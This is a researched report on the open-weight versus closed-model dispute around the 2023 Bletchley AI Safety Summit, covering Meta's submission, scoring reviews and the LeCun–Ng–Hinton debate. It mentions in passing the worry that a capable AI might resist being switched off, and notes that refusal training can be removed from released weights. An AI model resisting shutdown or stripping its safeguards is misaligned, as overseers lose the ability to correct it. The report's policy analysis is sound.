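# Open-weight AI developers and open-source advocates at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

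## The summit, open models and the three claims in dispute

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting about the risks of the most capable AI models, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers, company executives, academics and civil society representatives attended, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration. The summit also became a focus for an argument about who may publish powerful models. Meta, some smaller developers and many open-source advocates objected that companies with closed models were using talk of catastrophe to win licensing rules that would shut out rivals.

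### The meeting

The organisers wanted a small event. Matt Clifford, a leading figure in the planning, expected around 100 people, citing the size of the venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts the actual attendance at about 150 representatives. The guest list caused some resentment. Most of the civil society groups in town for the summit were not invited and met at the British Library instead, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

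Eight roundtables filled most of the first day. Four dealt with risks: deliberate misuse, sudden jumps in capability, loss of human control, and the effects of AI on society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's advance programme for the two days, listed both subjects of the dispute among the topics for the national policymakers' table: "licensing, and approaches to open-source AI models". On the second day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a smaller group of governments, companies and experts, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, met her foreign counterparts.

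The organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables, as Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one* recorded, so outsiders depend heavily on official texts, which differ in weight. Countries agreed the Declaration. The chairs' summaries are short accounts of each roundtable, which the UK government published in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) as chair of the summit and expressly not as UK policy. A line in one of these summaries is decent evidence that a subject came up, but no country signed it.

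The two-day summit produced no licensing scheme. The countries present backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some governments and companies agreed on a plan for governments to test the next generation of models before release, and the UK announced an AI Safety Institute to do its share of the testing.

### What changes when a developer releases the weights

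A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. The larger models of 2023 had hundreds of billions of them. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word across millions or billions of documents, and the training software adjusts the weights until the predictions become good. The most capable models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop in 2023, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, and the first stage took the vast majority of the computing. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, then shapes how the model behaves and can teach it to refuse harmful requests. It costs far less than the first stage. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again to suit their own purposes without paying for the first stage.

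A closed model's weights stay with the developer. Customers use the model through a product such as a chatbot, or through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it requests and receive replies. These requests pass through systems the developer controls, so the developer can look for abuse, cut off a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.

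Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, traced the benefits and dangers of open release to the same five properties. More people get access to the model, and they can adapt it much more freely than an API allows. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital need not send patient records to a technology company. The developer cannot take copies back and, by default, cannot see how people use them.

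These properties are hard to separate. A researcher who studies how a model refuses dangerous requests needs the same access as someone who wants to train the refusals away. Developers also can't easily limit a release to selected people. Meta intended its first LLaMA model, released in early 2023, for approved researchers, but copies soon spread well beyond them. Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode as proof that such restrictions are hard to enforce. Release is also irreversible, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can recall them afterwards, and a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it.

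The contrast between open and closed models is less sharp in practice. Researchers used replies from GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, to train an open model called Alpaca, which lacked the original's safety features. The UK government also noted that an API may take less skill to use than a downloaded model, which could make misuse easier. Large open models also need powerful hardware, so many people who wanted to run one in 2023 had to rent computing from a hosting company. Unlike the developer, the host can monitor to some extent what its customers run.

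### Open-weight and open-source

In 2023 almost everyone in this argument, including government officials, called such models "open source". In software, the term more strictly requires a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share a program for any purpose. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, was called open source but did not meet that definition.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* grants free use, copying and modification, with conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Fortune (2023) observed that this seemed to exclude a few competitors, including Snapchat, which had 750 million users. Licensees may not use Llama 2 or its output to improve a rival language model. An attached policy prohibits many uses, including military work, illegal drugs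 and the operation of critical infrastructure. The agreement describes the model as "Meta's proprietary Llama 2".

Within days, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejected Meta's "open source" label for Llama 2. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it found that Llama 2 violated the definition's bans on discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of use. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its own models, applauded the release but made the same complaint, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*. Tse and colleagues note a separate shortfall in what developers publish. Most frontier models called open source come without their training data or training pipeline, so "open-weight" is the accurate term.

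The difference between the two labels hardly matters for safety. A use policy will not stop somebody who is planning a crime, and Meta cannot see when someone breaches it. The difference matters more for the politics, because Meta argued in the name of open source while its own terms restricted use by its largest competitors.

### Where the frontier lay, and who was on it

The summit's subject was "frontier AI", which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The Declaration uses nearly the same wording and adds certain narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The definition depends on a model's capability and not on how its developer releases it, so an open-weight model counts as frontier AI once it performs as well as the best models,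 while a closed model that lags behind them does not. The threshold changes as the most advanced models change.

In the autumn of 2023, though, the models that met the test were mostly closed. The discussion paper's examples were the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs in the same group. Developers of open-weight models included Meta, with Llama 2; Mistral, a young French company that had just released its first model; Stability AI, known for the image generator Stable Diffusion; and EleutherAI, with a family of research models called Pythia. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance listed all of them as confirmed attendees. "Closed" describes what a company did with its best models at the time, which can change. OpenAI had released weights in 2019 and has since done so again.

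Meta did not fit neatly into either camp. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) named it with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the few companies that had the money, staff, data and computing power to build frontier models. Most of the experts who contributed to the paper did not expect open models to catch up with the leading laboratories, but it singled out Meta as having the resources to compete. The gap has since narrowed considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the lead of closed models at less than a year, and the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at four to eight months.

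In 2023, a rule limited to frontier models would have applied first to the same closed companies that were accused of wanting it. Whether it would also have hurt open developers depended on where the threshold was set, whether it stayed there as ordinary models improved, and what the rule required.

### Three claims that people run together

The complaint against the closed companies combines three claims: that warnings about frontier AI overstated the danger, that licensing would entrench the companies already in the lead, and that closed companies promoted the danger in order to get licensing. Each can be true while the others are false. Drug approval favours large firms because it makes medicines more expensive to bring to market, but some drugs are dangerous. A company can sincerely fear its own technology and still lobby for a bad rule, and it can also warn of a real hazard for cynical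 reasons.

The claim about risk has two parts, one about catastrophe from frontier models in general and the other about open release. On the first, the UK government reported before the summit that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models, and that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely. The second should be judged by marginal risk, which is the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, the internet and other tools. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that most existing studies of misuse had not clearly measured this. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of risks for open models because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. So a person could dismiss fears of losing control of AI and still worry about giving criminals a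 capable model. Evidence on risk comes from experiments that compare what people can do with and without a given model, tests of what models can do, and records of actual misuse.

In the policy claim, licensing means that a developer must have government permission before it trains or releases certain models, and doesn't refer to software licences such as Llama 2's. The fear is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to govern. Licensing could lead to capture if only large firms can afford to comply. But training a frontier model was already so expensive that the UK government saw significant barriers to entry without licensing, so this concern depends on how much a licence would add. The conditions attached to a licence could matter more. Suppose a regulator required developers to monitor use, or to be able to withdraw a faulty model. Meta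 could pay any fee and still be unable to comply, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model it has released openly.

Some participants at Bletchley suggested that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. The UK government described this as a set of "gates" before deployment. The suggestion lacked the details needed to determine how such gates would treat open models. Judging the policy claim requires the text of actual proposals (including their thresholds and exemptions), estimates of compliance costs, and the experience of places that later passed laws.

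Of the three claims, the one about motive is the hardest to establish. In a preparatory paper, the UK government, which hosted the summit, observed that many of the experts who predicted artificial general intelligence soon, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, had a commercial interest in it. It judged that such incentives were highly likely to influence what industry figures said. But the incentive it described was the wish to attract investors and users, and companies might well exaggerate the power of their products for that reason without wanting to be licensed. The paper also tentatively raises the possibility of regulatory capture, in which the originators of a few closed models gain disproportionate influence over their own regulation, but it doesn't accuse any company of pursuing this. CSIS reported that many civil society groups were blunter and saw the summit's narrow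 scope as a sign that powerful corporations had co-opted AI safety.

A company's interest in an outcome is weak evidence of its intent, and Meta and Mistral also had an interest, since they stood to gain if governments left open models alone. Doubts about a company's motives are a good reason to discount its testimony about danger, but not an experiment that outsiders can repeat. Better evidence of motive would show what the companies asked officials for in private and when, whether they backed rules that went against their own interests, whether their warnings began before they had a market to protect, and who chose the summit's agenda.

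## Participation records and Meta's written submission

The guest list mostly refutes the simplest complaint about the summit, that its organisers kept open developers out. The UK government last updated its list of confirmed attendees on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. The list has 40 industry and related bodies, 46 from academia and civil society, 27 governments besides the UK's, and seven multilateral organisations.

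### Open developers on the guest list

At least eight of the organisations on the list were on the open side, counting any that, by October 2023, had released the weights of its leading model, hosted open models for others, or campaigned for open release. The industry group included six of them: Meta, Mistral, Stability AI, EleutherAI, Databricks (a data company that had released a language model called Dolly) and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. The government listed the other two under academia and civil society. These were the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi that released the Falcon models, and the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Some of the other organisations on the list signed Mozilla's open letter defending openness.

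That makes six of the 40 industry bodies, or 15%, and eight of the 86 non-governmental ones, or 9%. These shares are small, but the closed companies at the centre of the complaint were no more numerous. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind (listed separately), Microsoft and the chatbot start-up Inflection attended, along with the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body that four of these companies had founded that July. Counting anyone who had ever released a model's weights as open would add Google, Alibaba and OpenAI to the open side and would no longer separate the two camps.

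The list skews more obviously toward US firms and larger companies. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found that 20 of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States. Of the 34 technology companies among the 40, 18 were large established firms, and the 16 start-ups tended to be older and bigger ones.

Traditional open-source software organisations were less well represented than the companies releasing weights. The list includes neither the Open Source Initiative, which had rejected Meta's use of the term "open source", nor OpenUK, which represents open technology businesses in the UK. OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, broadly supported the government's aims but wanted a wider range of people involved, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*. The complaint of exclusion therefore has some merit for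 volunteers and small software businesses, but very little for Meta.

A list of organisations also can't show who spoke, for how long, or whose concerns shaped the agenda. The government wrote the programme, which by mid-October listed open-source AI as a topic for both the roundtable on sudden jumps in capability and the one for national policymakers. The chairs' summaries don't provide this information either. Those that the UK government published for the second day name only the ministers who chaired.

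Some evidence suggests that the objectors' arguments reached officials before the summit. The government and its partners held 24 consultation events beforehand, where some participants argued that open models would give the UK a competitive advantage and that most real-world use of AI would come to rely on them. The government also recorded a warning that compliance costs could favour the technology giants and lead to regulatory capture. It cautioned that a view in its summary might have come from a single participant, and the summary does not show how much weight anyone gave these arguments.

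### Meta's people, and the smaller room on day two

Meta sent Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Sir Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, named both men in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* and described the company as turning up in force. UKTN (2023) had reported in advance that Clegg would represent Meta.

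On the second day, the prime minister held smaller sessions with their own invitations, so the full guest list does not show who took part in them. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023) described two of these sessions. The first was for a small group of governments and international bodies. The second brought in leading AI companies, including Meta, and some academics and civil society to discuss government testing of new models.

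A week after the summit, Matt Clifford, who had helped plan it, explained the company invitations to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). The organisers invited nine developers. Seven (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had already made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The organisers then added Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. Clifford said that Mistral's focus on open source made it an important voice to include.

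So the organisers sought out an open developer for the more exclusive meeting, and two of the nine companies there published their models' weights, a larger share than on the first day. But Stability AI, EleutherAI and Hugging Face were not among the nine. The two companies speaking for open models were one of the world's largest technology firms and a start-up that, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, had raised $113 million in its first month.

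Access before the summit was less even. Clifford also told the committee that three leading frontier laboratories had agreed over the summer to let the government's AI taskforce examine their models. These were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all closed developers. Such an arrangement gives a company regular contact with officials while they plan an event, but it doesn't show that the company used the contact to shape the agenda.

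### What Meta told the government

In September 2023 the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the web page that collects the policies, also includes one from Inflection. Of these seven companies, only Meta routinely released the weights of its leading language models, so its submission is the only formal account of how an open-weight developer proposed to meet the government's requests.

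The request covered nine areas:

- responsible capability scaling, meaning rules for when to build or release a more capable model
- model evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
- reporting and sharing information about models
- security, including the security of model weights
- channels for reporting vulnerabilities
- ways to identify AI-generated material
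- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- control and auditing of training data

On the same day, the government published a long paper with the same title, which divided the nine areas into 42 practices. Six of the areas matched the White House commitments of July 2023. The UK government proposed adding misuse and training data, so Meta's answer on misuse addressed a question that its earlier promises had not covered.

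On capability scaling, the government suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause if a model crossed one before the right safeguards were ready. In its submission, Meta (2023) replied with its record: a decade of safety research, five "pillars" of responsible AI and its signature on the White House commitments. It gave no threshold and no condition for pausing. (It published a framework with thresholds in 2025.)

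The section on testing is more detailed. Employees, contractors and outside firms tried to draw harmful replies from Llama 2, using hypothetical questions, role play, misspellings and languages other than English. Meta also tested specifically whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It reported only that "findings on these topics were marginal and were mitigated".

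That clause is the submission's only direct evidence on catastrophic misuse, and it is hard to interpret because Meta did not describe the tests, give any numbers or say what it was comparing the model with. "Marginal" could mean that Llama 2 knew little about weapons, or that it knew a fair amount but added little to what a search engine would provide. "Mitigated" is more troubling because, if Meta dealt with the findings by training the model to refuse, anyone with the weights could train the refusals away. The government's paper recommended giving outside testers versions of a model without safety training, because users of an open model may be able to remove the protections.

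Meta pointed to a public test at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people probed its model and those of several other companies. The convention took place in August 2023, a month after Meta released Llama 2, so Meta could use the results to improve its next version but could not fix the copies that people had already downloaded.

On security, Meta promised to treat the unreleased weights of frontier systems as core intellectual property, to limit access to staff who needed it, and to watch for insiders who might leak them. The promise does not, and could hardly, extend to weights that Meta has chosen to publish. This limit came from the White House commitment, which the closed companies had also signed and which covered only "proprietary and unreleased model weights". It committed both kinds of company to preventing theft but did not bar them from publishing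 weights.

Meta's whole answer on monitoring misuse was "See response above", which referred to its answer on vulnerability reporting. That answer lists a page for reporting faults in Llama 2, a form for risky outputs, Meta's existing channel for security bugs, and an email address for violations of the use policy. All of these depend on somebody choosing to write in, which a person using the model for fraud will not do. Under another heading, Meta explained that software and staff review people's conversations with its own chatbots. Leaving this out of the answer on misuse made the company look less interested in the subject than it was.

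In the same section on vulnerabilities, Meta praised the thousands of outside contributors who help find faults in open systems, then conceded, "Not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences". Meta was therefore not demanding that companies publish everything, but it did not say how to tell which models are unsuitable or who should decide. The government acknowledged that the benefits of open models to researchers may sometimes outweigh the risks. On paper, the two sides agreed that some models should be open and others should not, but they did not settle which ones or whether a company may decide alone.

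### Last place, by two reckonings

Within days, a group led from Cambridge had scored six of the companies' submissions against the government's 42 practices. For *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues had 15 raters give each company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it possibly met and none for each it failed to meet, for a maximum of 84. At least two people assigned and checked each score.

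| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | Capability scaling |
| OpenAI | 74% | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting and sharing information |
| Meta | 48% | Security of weights; misuse |

The scores rate the companies' written submissions. Anthropic lost points on training data largely because it seemed to have misread the question as asking about customers' data, and Amazon's answers were short. Meta scored well on research into risks and lost points mainly in the two areas where releasing weights makes the most difference. The reviewers acknowledged that this touched on the dispute over open models.

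The government had anticipated this difficulty, and explained in its paper that the section on misuse was about models that companies offer through an API. It said that developers who release weights see less of how people use their models, so they cannot use many of the methods in the section, though they can still try to enforce their licences. An API lets the developer keep oversight of the model and change or withdraw it. The government also said that open access to low-risk models allows more public scrutiny and testing.

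By a rough calculation, excluding the practices that no open-weight developer could carry out would raise Meta's poor mark from 48% to about 53% at most. Four of the 42 practices are plainly impossible for a model that people run on their own machines: filtering inputs and outputs, restricting suspicious users of an API, withdrawing the model in an emergency, and monitoring the running system for signs of attack. Together they are worth eight of the 84 available points, so excluding them lowers the maximum to 76. The review's article reports each company's total but not its mark on each practice, so the calculation assumes the case that favours Meta most, in which it scored nothing on these four and keeps all of its roughly 40 points.

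| Practices removed | Maximum points | Meta's highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 48% |
| The four impossible ones | 76 | 53% |
| All six on misuse | 72 | 56% |
| All 14 on misuse and security | 56 | 71% |

The last row is far too generous to Meta. It leaves out practices that any developer can follow, such as vetting staff and planning for a security breach, and is calculated as if Meta had earned nothing for them, although Meta had described its protections against insiders. The second row is the fairest adjustment, and Meta still ranks last in it. Amazon's 58% is about 49 points, so even if Amazon had earned full marks on all four removed practices, it would keep 41 of the remaining 76 points, or 54%.

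Meta lost about 44 points, at most eight of which can have come from the four impossible practices. The way it releases its models explains part of the gap, but thin answers must explain much of the rest, since Anthropic lost only about 15 points in total.

A second ranking, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also put Meta last. Nate Soares and Matthew Gray ranked the same six companies, and Gray summed up Meta as believing in open source and "fighting the brief at several points". Their ranking adds less support than it might seem to, because they had seen the Cambridge scores and MIRI wants an indefinite halt to progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Soares also wrote that publishing weights already did more harm than good. Gray noted that unless a company resists the questions or says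 something foolish, such documents contain little to evaluate, and its track record would reveal more.

### Was the yardstick unfair to open models?

Meta's defenders have a reasonable case. The government wrote the misuse section with APIs in mind, so an open-weight developer was bound to do badly on it. The government thanked research institutes, universities and groups focused on the risks of AI for help with the paper, but no open-source organisation, although Meta and the other companies saw it before publication. The scoring added to the disadvantage. The government had presented the 42 practices as options, without recommending any particular combination, and had said in its press release that best practices for frontier AI did not yet exist. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues nevertheless treated all 42 as best practice that companies should be following, and gave each the same weight,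 so a company could earn as much for conducting safety research, which all six did, as for being able to withdraw a dangerous model.

The reply is that the practices measure the ability to notice and stop abuse, which Meta had given up. If developers were excused from every control that their own choices had made impossible, a company that kept less control would have fewer questions to answer.

The reply seems right about those particular practices, but the 48% score does not measure danger. How much a loss of control matters depends on what the model can do, and if Llama 2 was as little help with weapons as Meta reported, losing control of it added little risk of that kind. The government's own passage separated low-risk models from higher-risk ones for this reason, whereas the scoring applied one scale to every company regardless of what its models could do. The closed companies' advantage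 was also partly theoretical. Five of the six mainly offered their models in a way that would have allowed a rapid withdrawal, but none fully met the practice of preparing for one.

### The agreement on testing

The second day's session on testing produced a short statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It names both Meta and Mistral AI as participants, so open developers did take part in the summit's main agreement with companies. The statement lists ten company names, but Clifford counted nine firms, since Google and Google DeepMind appear separately. The government participants were ten countries, including the UK and the United States, and the European Union. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration the day before, was not a party.

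The participants agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring outside testing before and after models are deployed, and planned to share results with one another where they safely could. Sunak argued that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

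The same words have different practical consequences for Meta and Mistral. They cannot recall a released model, so a test after deployment can do little more than warn people, and safety depends almost entirely on the test before release. That test also requires more access to the model. Clifford told MPs that governments should at least be able to examine a model in whatever form the public will receive it. For a chatbot, that means using the chatbot, but for an open model, he said, testers need the full model. The UK had not asked the companies for their weights at that stage, because the closed companies were not giving them to the public either. His principle would require Meta to hand over the weights of its next open model before publishing them.

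The statement does not mention open models, weights or licences, and it gives no government the power to stop a release. It was not binding either, and Clifford acknowledged to the committee that the companies could, in theory, walk away from it the next day.

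## Public statements and open letters

In its written statements, Meta was conciliatory and conceded that some models should not be open. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was much less diplomatic. In the weeks before the summit, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation. Several of the field's best-known researchers joined the argument that followed, mostly in interviews and posts on X.

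### LeCun's argument

LeCun set out much of his case in an October interview with the Financial Times. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he warned that regulating AI research and development could be counterproductive and lead to regulatory capture in the name of safety. He blamed a "superiority complex" at the leading companies, which in his view thought nobody else was fit to develop AI safely.

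He also called the idea that today's AI could wipe out humanity "preposterous". He argued that existing models do not understand the world, plan or truly reason, so human-like AI would need several conceptual breakthroughs. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes his remark that if it did, Einstein would have been rich and powerful.

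LeCun's reasons don't go far enough. His point about missing breakthroughs is about timing, since he had no doubt that machines would eventually surpass people in most areas. His point about Einstein addresses a cruder worry than the one many safety researchers have, that a capable system might gather resources or resist being switched off because doing so helps with whatever goal it has. He also said little about people deliberately misusing AI, the danger most relevant to published weights.

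The accusation against named executives came on 29 October. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI risk, had written on X that nobody could refute the warnings of leading researchers with "snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were the ones doing the lobbying, in an exchange that DailyAI reproduced. His reasoning ran roughly like this:

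1. Scientists such as Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, warn of an AI catastrophe that is not going to happen.
2. Company bosses use these warnings to lobby for a ban on open research and development.
3. Governments regulate open-source AI "out of existence".
4. A few companies on the US West Coast and in China end up controlling AI.
5. People come to rely on AI for most of what they read and watch, so those companies control what the public sees, and democracy and cultural diversity suffer.

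LeCun blamed the executives and the scientists for different things, and some coverage blurred the distinction. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, a CNBC report, said he accused the executives of fuelling calls for a ban on advanced AI. In his post, LeCun accused Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio of supplying ammunition for a ban on open research. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* named OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, instead of Amodei. The distinction matters because LeCun's argument could hold even if Hinton and Bengio were sincere.

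The argument is weakest at the third step. LeCun wrote that if the fear campaigns succeeded, control by a few companies would follow "inevitably". That is nearly true by definition if success means an outright ban on open models, but much less obvious if it means milder rules, such as a duty to test a model before releasing it. LeCun did not distinguish between the two in the post. On 1 November he wrote more specifically that regulating the deployment of products was fine, and that it was necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. He opposed regulating research and development, particularly through limits on computing power.

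The distinction between research and products still leaves out the main case in dispute, which was publishing the weights of a finished model. That is more than research, but it isn't quite a product for a particular use. A rule that covered only products would apply to a company that built a medical chatbot on Llama 2, but it would not restrict which model weights Meta could publish.

LeCun's conclusion also depends heavily on how dangerous he thinks AI is. Someone who shares his fear of a few companies controlling AI could still accept that as the lesser evil if open release made mass-casualty attacks much easier. He can consistently believe that current AI is weak and that such control would be a disaster, because a system that cannot plan could still become the main way people look things up.

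In the same post he asserted that the vast majority of academics favoured open research and that very few believed the doomsday scenarios. Aussienomics' *The real doomsday scenario* quoted this passage approvingly. He may have been right, but he cited no survey, and one prominent scientist's impression of his colleagues is poor evidence of what most of them believe.

LeCun went further on 31 October, writing that at least one big technology company was publishing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". This implies that the others were lying about what they believed, but the post contains no evidence for that. LeCun also had an interest of his own, since he worked for Meta, the company he was praising. The Decoder argued that a researcher of his standing could choose his employer, so his statements should reflect his beliefs and not Meta's strategy. That seems fair, but The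 Decoder also suggested that he may have started the strategy, in which case it is hard to separate from his beliefs.

Hassabis told CNBC the same day that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and he denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He listed three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of controlling artificial general intelligence. He wanted discussion of regulating such systems to start early, before anything dangerous was imminent.

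His remark about misuse matters most for open models, because he called misuse a question of proliferation and access. LeCun's post was mainly about fears of losing control, so it did not address this point. Hassabis defended his company's motives but did not say whether rules on access would leave the market to a few firms.

### Ng and the case against licensing

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded the research group Google Brain and once taught Altman, attacked licensing in an interview with the Australian Financial Review that week. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he argued that two bad ideas, that AI could drive humanity extinct and that governments should impose burdensome licensing requirements, together produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI, which would "crush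 innovation". He supported what he called thoughtful regulation, but thought that no regulation would be better than the rules being proposed.

In LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, Aswin Prabhakar of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, described two ways licensing might do harm. Large firms can bear the costs of compliance more easily than start-ups, and volunteers may stop sharing their work if the law makes developers liable for what strangers do with their tools. Prabhakar proposed exceptions for open-source projects rather than abandoning regulation.

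Some objectors overstated what governments were doing. Ala Shaabana of the Opentensor Foundation, which promotes open AI, complained to the same outlet that President Biden's executive order of 30 October would force developers to get official approval to train a model. But the order had no licensing requirement and was, on balance, good news for people who favour openness, according to Normal Tech's *What the executive order means for openness in AI*. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote that analysis, had himself publicly defended open models.

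Ng's objection to licensing does not depend on anyone's bad faith, but he also criticized large companies' motives. He said that large companies that would rather not compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He was more cautious when the interviewer brought up Altman, saying that he could not read his former student's mind, but that many large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open models. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) quoted the more cautious statement.

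Nobody would seriously dispute that AI companies have an interest in shutting out competitors, but Ng gave no evidence that they intend to. An interview is good evidence of the position someone will defend in public, but of little else. Denials are limited in the same way, because an executive who wanted to shut out competitors would deny it as firmly as one who did not.

Altman replied briefly to Ng at Cambridge University a few days later, saying he respected Ng but disagreed, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Sam Altman debacle reflects a wider debate over AI safety*. He said more at a business summit in San Francisco on 16 November, the day before OpenAI's board removed him. Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, reported that he did not want regulators to go after start-ups or open-source models, or to endorse regulatory capture. OpenAI's requests to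 governments are better evidence of its position than either remark.

Hinton wrote in reply to Ng that he had left Google that year so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, and that this did not fit the theory of a "big-tech conspiracy". This is a strong reply to the idea that commercial interests explain all the alarm, because Hinton was one of the most prominent people raising it and had left a large technology company to do so. It is a weaker reply to Ng, who had said that some large companies were spreading fear, not that everyone who was afraid worked for them.

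LeCun sided with Ng and told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to lock up AI research to protect their businesses, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). By saying "inadvertently", LeCun could accept Hinton's honesty and keep his theory about business motives, but this also means the theory has no bearing on whether Hinton was right about the danger.

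Hinton also mocked the idea that openness makes AI safer by proposing to open-source nuclear weapons for the same reason. The comparison holds only if the models can do damage on a roughly similar scale, which his opponents denied.

Bengio's public position was hard to reconcile with the capture theory. He had written on his website that he signed a March open letter asking developers to slow work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model. That slowdown would have restricted OpenAI before almost anyone else, so it would be an odd request to make on OpenAI's behalf. Elon Musk, who signed the same letter, replied to Ng that the risk lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". A rule limited to such clusters would spare most of the small developers Ng was worried about, though not Meta. LeCun objected to limits on computing power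 in any case.

Two weeks after the summit, Ng returned to the subject in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter to readers of his newsletter. Like LeCun, he wanted governments to regulate applications, such as a medical device that uses a language model, and to leave the underlying technology alone. He repeated that some companies were exaggerating the risks, and said that some nonprofits and individuals were too. But his account of his talks with officials fits poorly with LeCun's chain of steps. He reported that few senior US officials took extinction seriously, and that the topic tended to make them roll their eyes. They worried about disinformation, and one faction was willing to restrict open models to keep them from the country's adversaries. If Ng was right, ordinary national-security concerns threatened open models in the US more than stories about runaway AI did. He thought the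 EU was more concerned about extinction.

He has since repeated his charge of regulatory capture. In a 2026 letter, *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, he described years of intense lobbying for laws that would cause regulatory capture or suppress open source. He did not oppose all AI regulation, however, and called a new White House order on frontier models a reasonable compromise, though a close call.

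### Clegg and the nearer harms

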